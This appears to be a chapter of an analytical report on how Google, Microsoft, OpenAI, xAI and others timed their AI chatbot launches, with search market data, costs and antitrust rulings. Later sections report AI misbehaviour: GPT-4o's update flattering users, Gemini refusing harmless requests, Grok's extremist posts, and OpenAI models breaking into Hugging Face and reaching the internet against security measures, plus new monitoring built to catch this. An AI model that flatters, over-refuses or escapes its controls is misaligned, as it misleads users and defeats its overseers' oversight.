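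Chatbot answers would have cost Google far more than they cost Microsoft, by a rough estimate. Bing's users held about 500 million chats in the first three months. If each chat involved five questions at two cents apiece, the chats cost Microsoft $50 million, less than half a percent of its yearly search and news advertising revenue. Summerlin put Google's traffic at roughly 8.5 billion searches a day. Answering a tenth of those by chatbot at two cents each would have cost $6.2 billion a year, more than the two points of market share in the example were worth. On these assumptions, Google shouldn't have put a chatbot into search even if the chatbot had been certain to work perfectly.

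In March 2023, Ruth Porat accepted that using language models for search was more expensive, but said the problem was not new for Google. According to Alphabet's transcript, she said Google had used AI in search for many years and had teams working on cheaper chips, software and models.

The cost of running a chatbot is a convincing reason for Google to keep Bard off the search page and start with a small model. It doesn't explain why Google refused to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, since providing that access would have cost almost nothing. It also can't explain the change of plan in December 2022, because chatbots had not suddenly become cheaper to run.

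### How the explanations compare

The table compares the main explanations with four decisions by Google and Microsoft.

| Explanation | Google refuses to release its chatbot, 2020–21 | Google decides to hurry, December 2022 | Microsoft launches Bing chat, February 2023 | Google keeps Bard off the search page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each company could gain or lose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
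| Cost to serve | No | No | No | Yes |
| Product quality | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Antitrust exposure | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Internal disputes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI's model | No | No | Partly | No |
| Leadership | Possibly | No | Partly | No |

The explanation in the first row fits all four decisions, but nobody outside the companies knows what values their executives gave G, W, q and L, so it is easy to choose ones that fit. The December 2022 decision is the strongest evidence for this explanation, because ChatGPT clearly increased the potential losses from waiting and little else changed in those nine days.

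**Product quality.** Google's early chatbots had serious faults, which gave it a good reason to wait in 2020. But Bard launched on a smaller version of LaMDA, so a better model doesn't explain its release. Microsoft did have a better model in GPT-4, which made Bing more useful and the launch more attractive but didn't make the chatbot well behaved.

**Antitrust exposure.** The timing of the US lawsuit over search doesn't fit well with antitrust as the reason Google waited. Google declined to release Meena months before the government sued in October 2020, and it sped up its AI products in December 2022, nine months before the trial. Competing with popular chatbots could even help Google in court. Still, its internal slides listed antitrust among the main risks of its planned AI products, and a company accused of running a monopoly might hesitate to extend its power into a new market.

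The internal disputes over Timnit Gebru and Blake Lemoine probably made Google's executives more worried about bad publicity. But those disputes can't explain Google's refusal to release Meena, which came before both. Google also decided to hurry before it had settled its employees' objections, and some employees tried to stop Bard.

Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI's model helps explain the timing of the new Bing. Microsoft had been testing Sydney since 2020 but launched the new Bing only after it had GPT-4. This reliance may also have made Microsoft's risks harder to judge, because OpenAI had trained the model and had been studying its faults for months.

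*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a similar arrangement, where one company provides a model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training. Competition makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The provider may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its work.

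Bing looks like the reverse of this. OpenAI, the provider, reportedly urged caution, and Microsoft, whose name was on the product, went ahead. Tsoy assumes that accidents don't damage the provider's reputation, but OpenAI had ChatGPT's reputation to protect. The model also covers how much companies spend on safety, not when they launch. It is still a good reason not to assume that competition always makes products less safe, because a company that suffers from its failures can gain customers by preventing them.

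**Leadership.** Nadella was impatient to use OpenAI's technology and eager to provoke Google, and a more cautious chief executive might have given the testers another month. But he was also in charge in 2016, when Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of releasing it. Pichai ran Google both when it held its chatbots back and when it hurried to release them, so his temperament can't explain the change.

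Leadership matters much more for the companies outside search. Anthropic had no search revenue to protect and could have gained a great deal by releasing Claude in the summer of 2022, so the launch rule would have favored a release unless a failure was both likely and very expensive. Amodei says he waited largely because he feared setting off a race that would harm other people, and the rule doesn't account for harm to others.

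## Search after the launches: market shares and Google's AI answers

The worked example of the launch decision assumed that the company that launched first would take two percentage points of the search market from the other. Bing's share of search traffic has grown by roughly that much since 2023. But it did not grow in Bing's first year with a chatbot, when Google's main search page had no AI answers for most users. Most of the growth came after Google had caught up.

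### Bing's and Google's shares

MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026) averages StatCounter's monthly figures for all devices. The US figures for September 2026 come from Colorlib, and the October figures from Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026).

| Period | Google, US | Bing, US | Google, world | Bing, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 87.21% | 6.91% | 92.08% | 3.20% |
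| 2023 | 88.57% | 6.64% | 92.36% | 2.98% |
| 2024 | 87.72% | 7.38% | 90.65% | 3.75% |
| 2025 | 86.10% | 7.98% | 89.92% | 4.03% |
| January to September 2026 | 85.39% | 9.53% | 90.42% | 4.85% |
| September 2026 | 85.2% | 9.9% | 89.94% | 5.29% |
| October 2026 | – | – | 91.05% | 4.80% |

Bing's average share fell slightly in 2023 in the United States and worldwide. By 2026 it had risen by 2.9 points in the United States and 1.9 points worldwide.

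Bing's desktop share is higher and much less steady. It was 10.24% worldwide in March 2024 and 12.21% in March 2025, according to The Hustle's *Global market share of leading desktop search engines 2015-2025*. It had fallen to 8.91% by August 2026, then jumped to 14.65% in September and 15.03% in October. Its US desktop share was 18.8% in October 2026, up from less than 10% in February 2023.

Searchlab warns against comparing desktop figures from before and after the September jump, which makes Microsoft's apparent gain uncertain. Microsoft's Edge browser and Apple's Safari rose suddenly at about the same time, and Cubbins (2026), in *Edge and Safari surge on desktop as Chrome slides*, asked whether this was just an analytics error. Edge uses Bing by default, so an error in counting Edge users would distort Bing's share too. StatCounter has made large mistakes before. In the spring of 2024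 it briefly showed Google's US share falling from 86.94% to 77.52% in a month, then corrected the figure to about 86%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Statcounter Fixes Search Engine Market Share Data* (2024).

Even accurate StatCounter figures would need careful interpretation, because they leave out searches where Google answers the question itself and the user doesn't click. The share of US Google searches that ended without a click rose from 60.45% in 2024 to 68.01% in early 2026, so the proportion with a click fell by about 19%. If every search engine had kept the same number of searches as in 2024 and only Google's clicks had fallen, Google's measured US share would have dropped from 87.7% to 85.2%, slightly more than it actually did. This is an extreme case, since Bing also shows AI answers and has probably lost clicks too, but Google may have lost far fewer searches to Bing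 than the table suggests.

Bing's worldwide growth may also be partly due to a shift in web traffic toward desktop computers. Desktops produced 37% of the traffic StatCounter measured in 2024 and 46% in the first nine months of 2026. If Bing's share had stayed at 12% on desktops and under 1% on phones, this shift would have added about one point to its worldwide share, nearly all of its gain over that period.

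Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, credited AI for Bing's growth since early 2023. He said Bing had gained 2.1% of the market by the count of Comscore, another measurement company, and 3.4% by StatCounter's. MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Market Share Grows As Google's Slightly Declines* adds that Google had lost 1.2% by Comscore's count and 6.1% by StatCounter's. Both counts show Bing growing, but StatCounter's figure for Google's loss is about five times Comscore's.

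### What Microsoft earned

Microsoft's search advertising revenue, after payments to partners, grew 16% year over year in the third quarter of 2025, 10% in the fourth and 12% in the first quarter of 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Bing Shows Signs Of Growth With 1B User Milestone Announcement* reports that Microsoft then expected growth to slow to the high single digits. Growth was 12% again in the third quarter of 2026.

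This growth is healthy, but Google's much larger search business grew faster for part of that time. Its "Search & other" revenue rose 17% in the last quarter of 2025 (Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*) and 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). The companies measure revenue differently, since Google's figure includes the money it passes on to partners. Still, there is little sign that Bing's extra traffic won Microsoft a larger share of advertisers' money in those months.

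At Microsoft's 2023 estimate of $2 billion a point, a gain of 1.9 points would be worth about $3.7 billion a year. That is probably too high, because Bing earns nothing from a visit to a website unless it also sells ads. If the launch produced the gain, the return would still be respectable, since the scandals did Microsoft so little harm.

In April 2026, Satya Nadella said on a call that Bing had reached 1 billion monthly active users for the first time. Microsoft had reported 100 million daily users in March 2023, but the two figures aren't comparable, because someone who uses Bing once a month counts toward the billion and adds very little to the daily total. It is also unclear whether the billion includes people who use Copilot, as Microsoft now calls its chatbot. Search Engine Journal suggested that many of these users search rarely or reach Bing through default settings, since Bing's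 worldwide search share was only about 5%. On the same call, Nadella said Microsoft was doing the work needed to "win back fans" of its consumer products.

### Nadella's testimony

Nadella had already given a much more modest account of Bing's prospects when he testified in the US government's antitrust case on 2 October 2023, eight months after saying he wanted to make Google dance. He described searching on Google as a daily habit like brushing one's teeth, as Oreskovic reported in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (2023). He attributed his earlier claims to "exuberance" at the prospect of raising Bing's market share from 3% to perhaps 3.5%.

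The judge asked Nadella whether AI could weaken Google's position. He answered that Google would keep its advantage and that AI might even strengthen it. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) pointed out that it was in his interest to say so, since boasting about Bing would have helped Google's case.

In February he had the opposite interest, because he was promoting a new product, so neither statement deserves much trust by itself. The market data supports the testimony better, because Bing's share did not rise in 2023. His figure of 3.5% proved too pessimistic, but Bing did not pass it until 2024.

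### What the court decided

Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google was "a monopolist" and had illegally protected its position by paying to be the exclusive default search engine. He accepted that Google's engineers had built the best search engine, but found that the defaults gave it a large advantage. About half of US searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts. On Edge, where Bing was the default, Bing handled about 80% of searches. Google had estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple chose another default.

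Judging by those numbers, a company could gain far more market share by becoming the default on iPhones than the two or three points Bing has gained in more than three years with a chatbot.

In 2024, Mehta did not think chatbots had changed the market much. He found that generative AI had not yet replaced the basic parts of a search engine or removed its need for large amounts of user data. But he cited the race between Bing's chatbot and Bard as an example of competition improving search.

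Judge Amit Mehta took chatbots much more seriously when he decided on remedies in the Google search case on 2 September 2025. He wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive contracts, including for the Gemini app, so that Google couldn't shut out other chatbots as it had shut out other search engines. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. In December 2025, he limited default contracts to one year.

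Google's late start unexpectedly helped it in court. Google had failed to prevent ChatGPT's success, and that success helped persuade the judge that the market could become competitive without a breakup of Google.

### The Gemini image generator

Google's first major AI embarrassment after Bard came from a precaution against stereotyping. In February 2024, Google let people generate images with Gemini, the new name for Bard. Image generators learn from existing pictures and often reproduce their stereotypes, for example by showing nearly all doctors as white men, so Google had trained Gemini to show a range of people. But when users asked for German soldiers from 1943, some of the soldiers were Black or Asian. Other users got similarly inaccurate images of popes and American founding fathers.

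Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after the launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Pichai told employees that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable". Alphabet's shares fell about 4% the following Monday, reducing its value by roughly $90 billion, nearly as much as the telescope error had.

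This is a weak test of incumbent caution because Google was not an incumbent in image generation. OpenAI and Midjourney already had popular products, so Google was trying to catch up. Google still responded cautiously to the failure. It left the rest of Gemini running but did not bring back images of people until late August, when it used a new model and at first offered them only to paying customers. Google's earlier experience had also shaped the failure. It had worried for years that its AI would produce stereotypes, and it seems to have tested less for the opposite mistake.

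### Glue on pizza

AI Overviews is a much better test, because Google put it on the search page that earned most of its money. After a year of opt-in trials, Google began showing the AI answers to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off and to eat at least one small rock a day.

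Liz Reid, Google's head of search, explained these answers in a blog post on 30 May. She said AI Overviews generally didn't make things up the way other chatbots did, because it wrote its answers from web pages that matched the question. But it could repeat a joke as fact. The advice about glue came from an old Reddit comment, and the advice about rocks came from an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that a geology website had republished. Hardly anyone had seriously asked how many rocks to eat, so the system found almost nothing except the joke. Reid also said that some of the most dangerous screenshots, including one about smoking during pregnancy, were fake.

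Google had spent years trying to make its chatbots' claims traceable to a source. The glue recommendation was traceable to a Reddit thread and was still terrible advice. A person reading the thread would probably have recognized the joke from its tone and context, but AI Overviews removed both and presented the advice as Google's own.

Reid listed more than a dozen changes. Google restricted the use of satire and forum posts, tried to detect nonsensical questions, and added protections for health questions. She said that answers broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million queries. Those policies cover things like hateful or dangerous material, so a wrong answer about history would not normally break them.

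Google also showed AI answers less often. BrightEdge, a company that tracks search results, found them on about 7% of the queries it sampled at the end of June 2024. Microsoft had made a similar choice when long conversations with Bing caused trouble. It shortened them and kept the chatbot available.

In December 2022, Google's leaders warned employees that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in its other products. By May 2024, the company was willing to risk such mistakes above its search results. The main reason was more likely ChatGPT's popularity than competition from Bing, which had taken no measurable share from Google in 2023. Google had also learned how people used AI answers from a year of opt-in testing, though it evidently hadn't found the problem with the joke about rocks. Reid conceded that testing couldn't fully replace millions of people trying new searches, which is close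 to what Microsoft's executives had said about Sydney.

### Two billion users

Google soon expanded AI Overviews, which had 1.5 billion monthly users by May 2025, according to Neowin's *Google AI Overviews reaches 1.5 billion monthly users, expanded to 200 countries* (2025), and 2 billion two months later, according to The Decoder's *Google reaches now billions with AI products*. Most of these people searched on Google as usual and found an AI answer above the links, without choosing an AI product.

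Estimates of how often Google's AI answers appear vary because each company tracks its own list of searches. Semrush found them for 6.49% of keywords in January 2025, 24.61% in July and 15.69% in November. BrightEdge found them on about 48% of its queries in February 2026, according to Colorlib.

In Semrush's data, 91.3% of the keywords with an AI Overview in January 2025 were requests for information. By the end of the year, that share had fallen to 57.1%, while keywords that suggested an intention to buy had become much more common. So Google had mostly started with searches that carry few ads. This protected its revenue, but it may not have protected users, because questions about symptoms or medicines are also requests for information. Google may have started there simply because a summary is more useful to someone asking how vaccines work than to someone looking for a cheap flight.

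In May 2025, Google opened AI Mode, a chatbot inside search, to everyone in the United States. Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* gave a figure of 75 million daily users that autumn. Pichai (2026) said in the July *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users since expanding worldwide in October 2025.

An outside estimate suggests lower use. SparkToro, a market research company, found that only 0.34% of US searches reached AI Mode in early 2026. If the share were the same across the 13.7 billion searches Google handles worldwide each day, AI Mode would get about 1.4 billion searches a month. But 75 million daily users must make at least 2.25 billion searches a month, so either one of the figures is misleading or Americans use AI Mode much less than other people do. A billion monthly users can also include many who tried it only once, as with Bing.

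### Did Google's delay cost it?

Google's search revenue has not obviously suffered. "Search & other" earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), compared with $42.6 billion in the last quarter of 2022. Pichai said searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Alphabet had already credited AI Overviews and AI Mode with increasing searches, particularly among younger people, on its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). These are Google's own claims, and the company doesn't give investors a total number of searches to check them against.

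The fear that chatbots would earn less than ordinary search was justified, however. Google's search revenue grew 12% in that quarter, down from 17% in the one before, and Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, named AI Mode as one of the reasons. AI Mode earns less per query than ordinary search, though he didn't say how much less. Schindler argued that most AI Mode queries were ones people would not otherwise have made. If he is right, those queries add revenue even though they earn less. Alphabet's shares still fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, partly because of disappointing earnings, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026).

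Google postponed this problem by keeping AI answers off most people's search pages until 2024, which also gave it time to make the answers cheaper. Pichai said in July 2026 that the cost of an AI Mode response was at its lowest since launch.

The delay may have hurt Google more outside traditional search. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, reported that Adam Fry of OpenAI said ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months and reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, objected that the comparison was missing a baseline. If 1.2 billion is a daily figure, it is about 9% of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches. OpenAI also decides which questions count as search-like.

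PPC Land reported an independent estimate by Datos, which defined search more broadly than StatCounter and covered 41 websites. Datos estimated that Google handled 73.7% of US desktop searches on those sites in the last quarter of 2025. That share is lower than the 85% to 90% usually reported for Google, but still far ahead of every other site's.

Google might have attracted some of ChatGPT's users if it had released LaMDA in 2022. But Google has since built a chatbot with a billion users, so being late did not keep it from attracting users. The six weeks between Bing chat's launch and Bard's matter even less, because ChatGPT was ahead of both.

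### How often the answers are wrong

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated the test in February 2026. The *Times* reported that the answers were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second, after Google had moved to a newer model.

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult for language models. Oumi's software searched Google for each one, captured the AI answer and collected the pages it cited. According to Oumi, one language model then judged whether the answer was correct, and another judged whether the cited pages supported it. People checked a sample of these judgments to estimate how often the models were wrong. Google said the study had "serious holes". The error rate in everyday searches could well be lower, since most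 people ask easier questions, but SimpleQA also leaves out medical advice and other questions where a mistake is more dangerous.

The answers became harder to check as they became more accurate. The Decoder reports that the linked sources did not support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. So the share of all answers that were both correct and supported fell from about 54% to 40%. The newer model may have answered more questions correctly without relying on the pages it cited. The greater accuracy helps users who take the answers on trust, but those who follow the links will often find no confirmation.

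*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected results for 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in the spring of 2026. It found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, which suggests that Google had learned from the Reddit joke. But nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear in those results, so Google was choosing them by a method other than its usual ranking.

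Publishers lose some ad revenue when Google answers searches with AI summaries. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025, users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits with one. In the study by Xu and colleagues, well over half of the cited pages carried ads, which earn nothing without visitors, while Google kept showing its own ads next to the summary.

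### Early launch, defaults and quality

Bing's growth could have come from Microsoft's early launch, its control of the defaults on Windows or its excellent model. The early launch is a less likely cause because Bing's share did not rise in 2023, when its chatbot was new and Google had nothing similar on its main page. Model quality is also less likely, because Bing's share did not rise that year even though it offered GPT-4 for free while OpenAI charged for it.

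Defaults explain the gap between Bing's desktop and mobile shares better than the chatbot does. In October 2026, Bing had 15.03% of the worldwide desktop market and 0.61% of the mobile market. The September jump makes the desktop figure doubtful, but the gap was already very wide in August. People can use Microsoft's chatbot as easily on a phone as on a computer, but phones don't come with Edge and Bing as the defaults. Bing's mobile share has fallen since the end of 2024, when it was 0.84%, according to StatCounter figures quoted by the forum administrator engine (2025) in *Worldwide Search Engine Market Share 2024*.

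A February 2026 survey by AUN Consulting found that Google's search share on Japanese PCs had fallen by more than 20% and that Bing's had risen by about as much. AI News NQ Analysis (2026) suggests that the integration of Bing into Windows 11 may be responsible. Bing chat was available around the world, so it is a poor explanation for such a large change in one country.

The defaults might help explain Bing's gains if more people were using Edge, but the evidence on Edge's growth conflicts. Microsoft says Edge gained market share for 20 consecutive quarters up to March 2026. StatCounter's figures in EMARKETER's *Chrome cements dominance as Edge falters in browser race* show Edge's worldwide desktop share falling from 13.8% to 10.4% in the year to September 2025. Microsoft and StatCounter may be measuring different groups of users, but Microsoft has not published enough detail to check.

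Distribution helped Google even more. AI Overviews reached 2 billion people because Google put it on a page they already used, even though it still got roughly one in seven of Oumi's questions wrong. Bing could not have reached that many people no matter when it launched.

But defaults don't guarantee success with chatbots. Copilot comes with Windows, yet it accounted for 2.18% of the visits that AI chatbots sent to websites in October 2026, according to Searchlab. ChatGPT, which became popular without being the default on anything, accounted for 51.58%. People had to change a habit to replace Google with Bing, but hardly anyone had a habit of using a chatbot in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT before Microsoft had released its own chatbot.

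## Tests of the pattern: OpenAI, xAI, Apple and Anthropic

The prediction that market leaders wait and challengers launch naturally fits Google and Microsoft in early 2023, because it is based on what they did. OpenAI, xAI, Apple and Anthropic have since faced similar decisions from different positions, and they often did the opposite of what it predicts.

### OpenAI tests GPT-4o in a week

OpenAI was an entrant when it released ChatGPT, but by 2024 it led the chatbot market and, if the pattern held, should have become more careful. It had done so on paper in December 2023, when it introduced the Preparedness Framework, its rules for checking whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. GPT-4o, which OpenAI planned to put into ChatGPT in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply those rules.

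The testers got one week. Three people familiar with the matter told *The Washington Post*, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet the launch date its leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

A member of the preparedness team, whom the *Post* also left unnamed, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had said afterward, "Let's not do it again". In April he had agreed with OpenAI's executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested.

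The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI could keep its date without releasing a dangerous model. But the plan only worked if a week was long enough to notice the danger. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, also had less time than usual to consider them.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned that week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most employees had expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, and no catastrophe followed.

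GPT-4o's release may have led to a different kind of harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged, among other things, that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing in order to launch before Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Longer testing of the same kind might not have helped, because the tests were designed to detect catastrophic risks rather than what the chatbot might tell a desperate teenager. But if the allegation about Google is right, OpenAI behaved in 2024 much as Google had after ChatGPT appeared.

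### An update that flattered its users

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. On 24 April, the company began rolling out an update to the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users extravagantly, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a new signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so the signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

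Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the experts who chatted with the model reported that it seemed slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured flattery, although employees had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI went with the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call".

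The A/B test was particularly bad at catching this fault, because people are unlikely to complain about a compliment. The bias that had distorted the training also made the test results look better. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly went against the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI saw by Sunday, 27 April, that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night and spent Monday restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Microsoft had kept Bing chat online in 2023 while repairing it. OpenAI could be stricter because it had an older model that users already liked, so it lost very little by withdrawing the new one.

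OpenAI most likely launched this update because it trusted its numbers over its testers and so underestimated the chance of failure. Competition doesn't explain this launch well. OpenAI expected the update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it, so it can't have expected to gain much. Under the launch rule, even a modest chance of failure should have held back an update that offered so little and would reach half a billion people. OpenAI's lead gave it more users for A/B tests, but it also meant that misleading results could harm more people.

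Afterward OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, invented facts and bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence was only a tester's impression. Before that, it had used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress.

### A clause about rivals and a second code red

Nine days before the flattering update, OpenAI published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so flattery fell far outside it. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability in an area such as biology, chemistry, or hacking needs strong safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

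The most controversial part concerns other companies. Suppose a competitor releases a model that has reached one of these thresholds, without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company could then lower its own requirements, but only if it

- has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
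- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to support this claim

The argument for the clause is that safeguards accomplish less once someone else offers the same dangerous capability without them. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, a refusal from ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks. The models of races with a shared danger rest on similar reasoning.

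However, a second unprotected model could still help people who would never have found the first, especially if the second belongs to the company with the most users. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself, at a time when it would be losing customers to a less careful competitor.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that the clause appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews. The condition about staying ahead of the competitor does protect against a spiral. If two companies both followed it, neither could let its standards fall below the other's. But a company that had made no such promise could pull the standards of those that had down to just above its own.

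The clause has no market-share condition, so a challenger could use it as easily as a leader. It still shows that OpenAI, as the leader, expected its risk tolerance to depend partly on what competitors did.

By December 2025 Google had caught up with OpenAI, though by improving its product and not by dropping safeguards. It had released Gemini 3 in November to excellent reviews, and its chatbot had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. On 1 December Sam Altman sent OpenAI's employees a memo declaring a "code red", the term Google's managers had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

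*The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. It also reported that the memo called for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had contributed to the flattering update in April. User signals are not inherently dangerous, and OpenAI knew much more about their side effects by then. But a leader that was waiting out of caution would be unlikely to have chosen that moment to rely on them more.

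### OpenAI pauses Astra, then releases it

OpenAI became more cautious in the summer of 2026. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as background to the company's new safeguards.

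*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release and put its largest training run on hold. The company also introduced monitoring that samples every token a model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

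Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI evidently decided that it had, because the model was out by 11 September. On that date, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described its launch as one of several major leaps in the industry. Demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

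OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while it decided whether Astra was safe to release. It had a fair reason, since most of the document dated from 2023 and no model had reached the top threshold. But a company that revises its rules just as they begin to constrain it can easily do so in its own favor.

OpenAI lost time and computing power to the delay, but the delay was short and followed an embarrassing break-in at another company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. Altman told employees that month that he was considering a voluntary pause together with competing companies. Unlike a pause by OpenAI alone, this would not let anyone else overtake it.

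### xAI and Grok's antisemitic posts

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its chatbot, Grok, had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so xAI was a challenger, but it had an unusual advantage in Musk's social network, X, with which it merged in March 2025. Anyone on X could summon Grok by mentioning it in a post. Unlike most of Bing's replies, Grok's were public, so everyone on X could see bad ones as soon as they were posted.

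xAI had a clear warning in May 2025, when Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, and promised to publish those instructions and have employees monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

Less than two months later, xAI changed the instructions again, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were especially likely to hate white people. xAI deleted many of the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text on X.

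On 12 July xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior". It said that a change in the software around the model had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X's users. The faulty instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Microsoft had blamed some of Bing's hostility on the chatbot reflecting users' tone, and xAI had instructed Grok to do this on X, where insults are common.

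The scandal did not delay xAI's next product, Grok 4, which the company launched on the night of 9 July, a day after the posts. xAI released it without the safety-testing report that its main competitors usually publish. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". He worked for a competitor, but the omission was easy to verify. xAI published a report the following month.

The consequences were mild. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI. *Wired* reported that another agency, which buys technology for the US government, had dropped xAI from a planned partnership because of Grok's posts. But in September that agency agreed to let the whole government use Grok, at 42 cents per organization.

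### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any picture posted on the site. People began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly under the original photograph.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group is hostile to X, and researchers can disagree about which images count as sexualized, but the total would still be very large if the estimate were several times too high.

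xAI had reason to expect this. In August 2025 it had released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter at *The Verge* found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. xAI's own rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. It evidently did not build the editing feature to enforce them.

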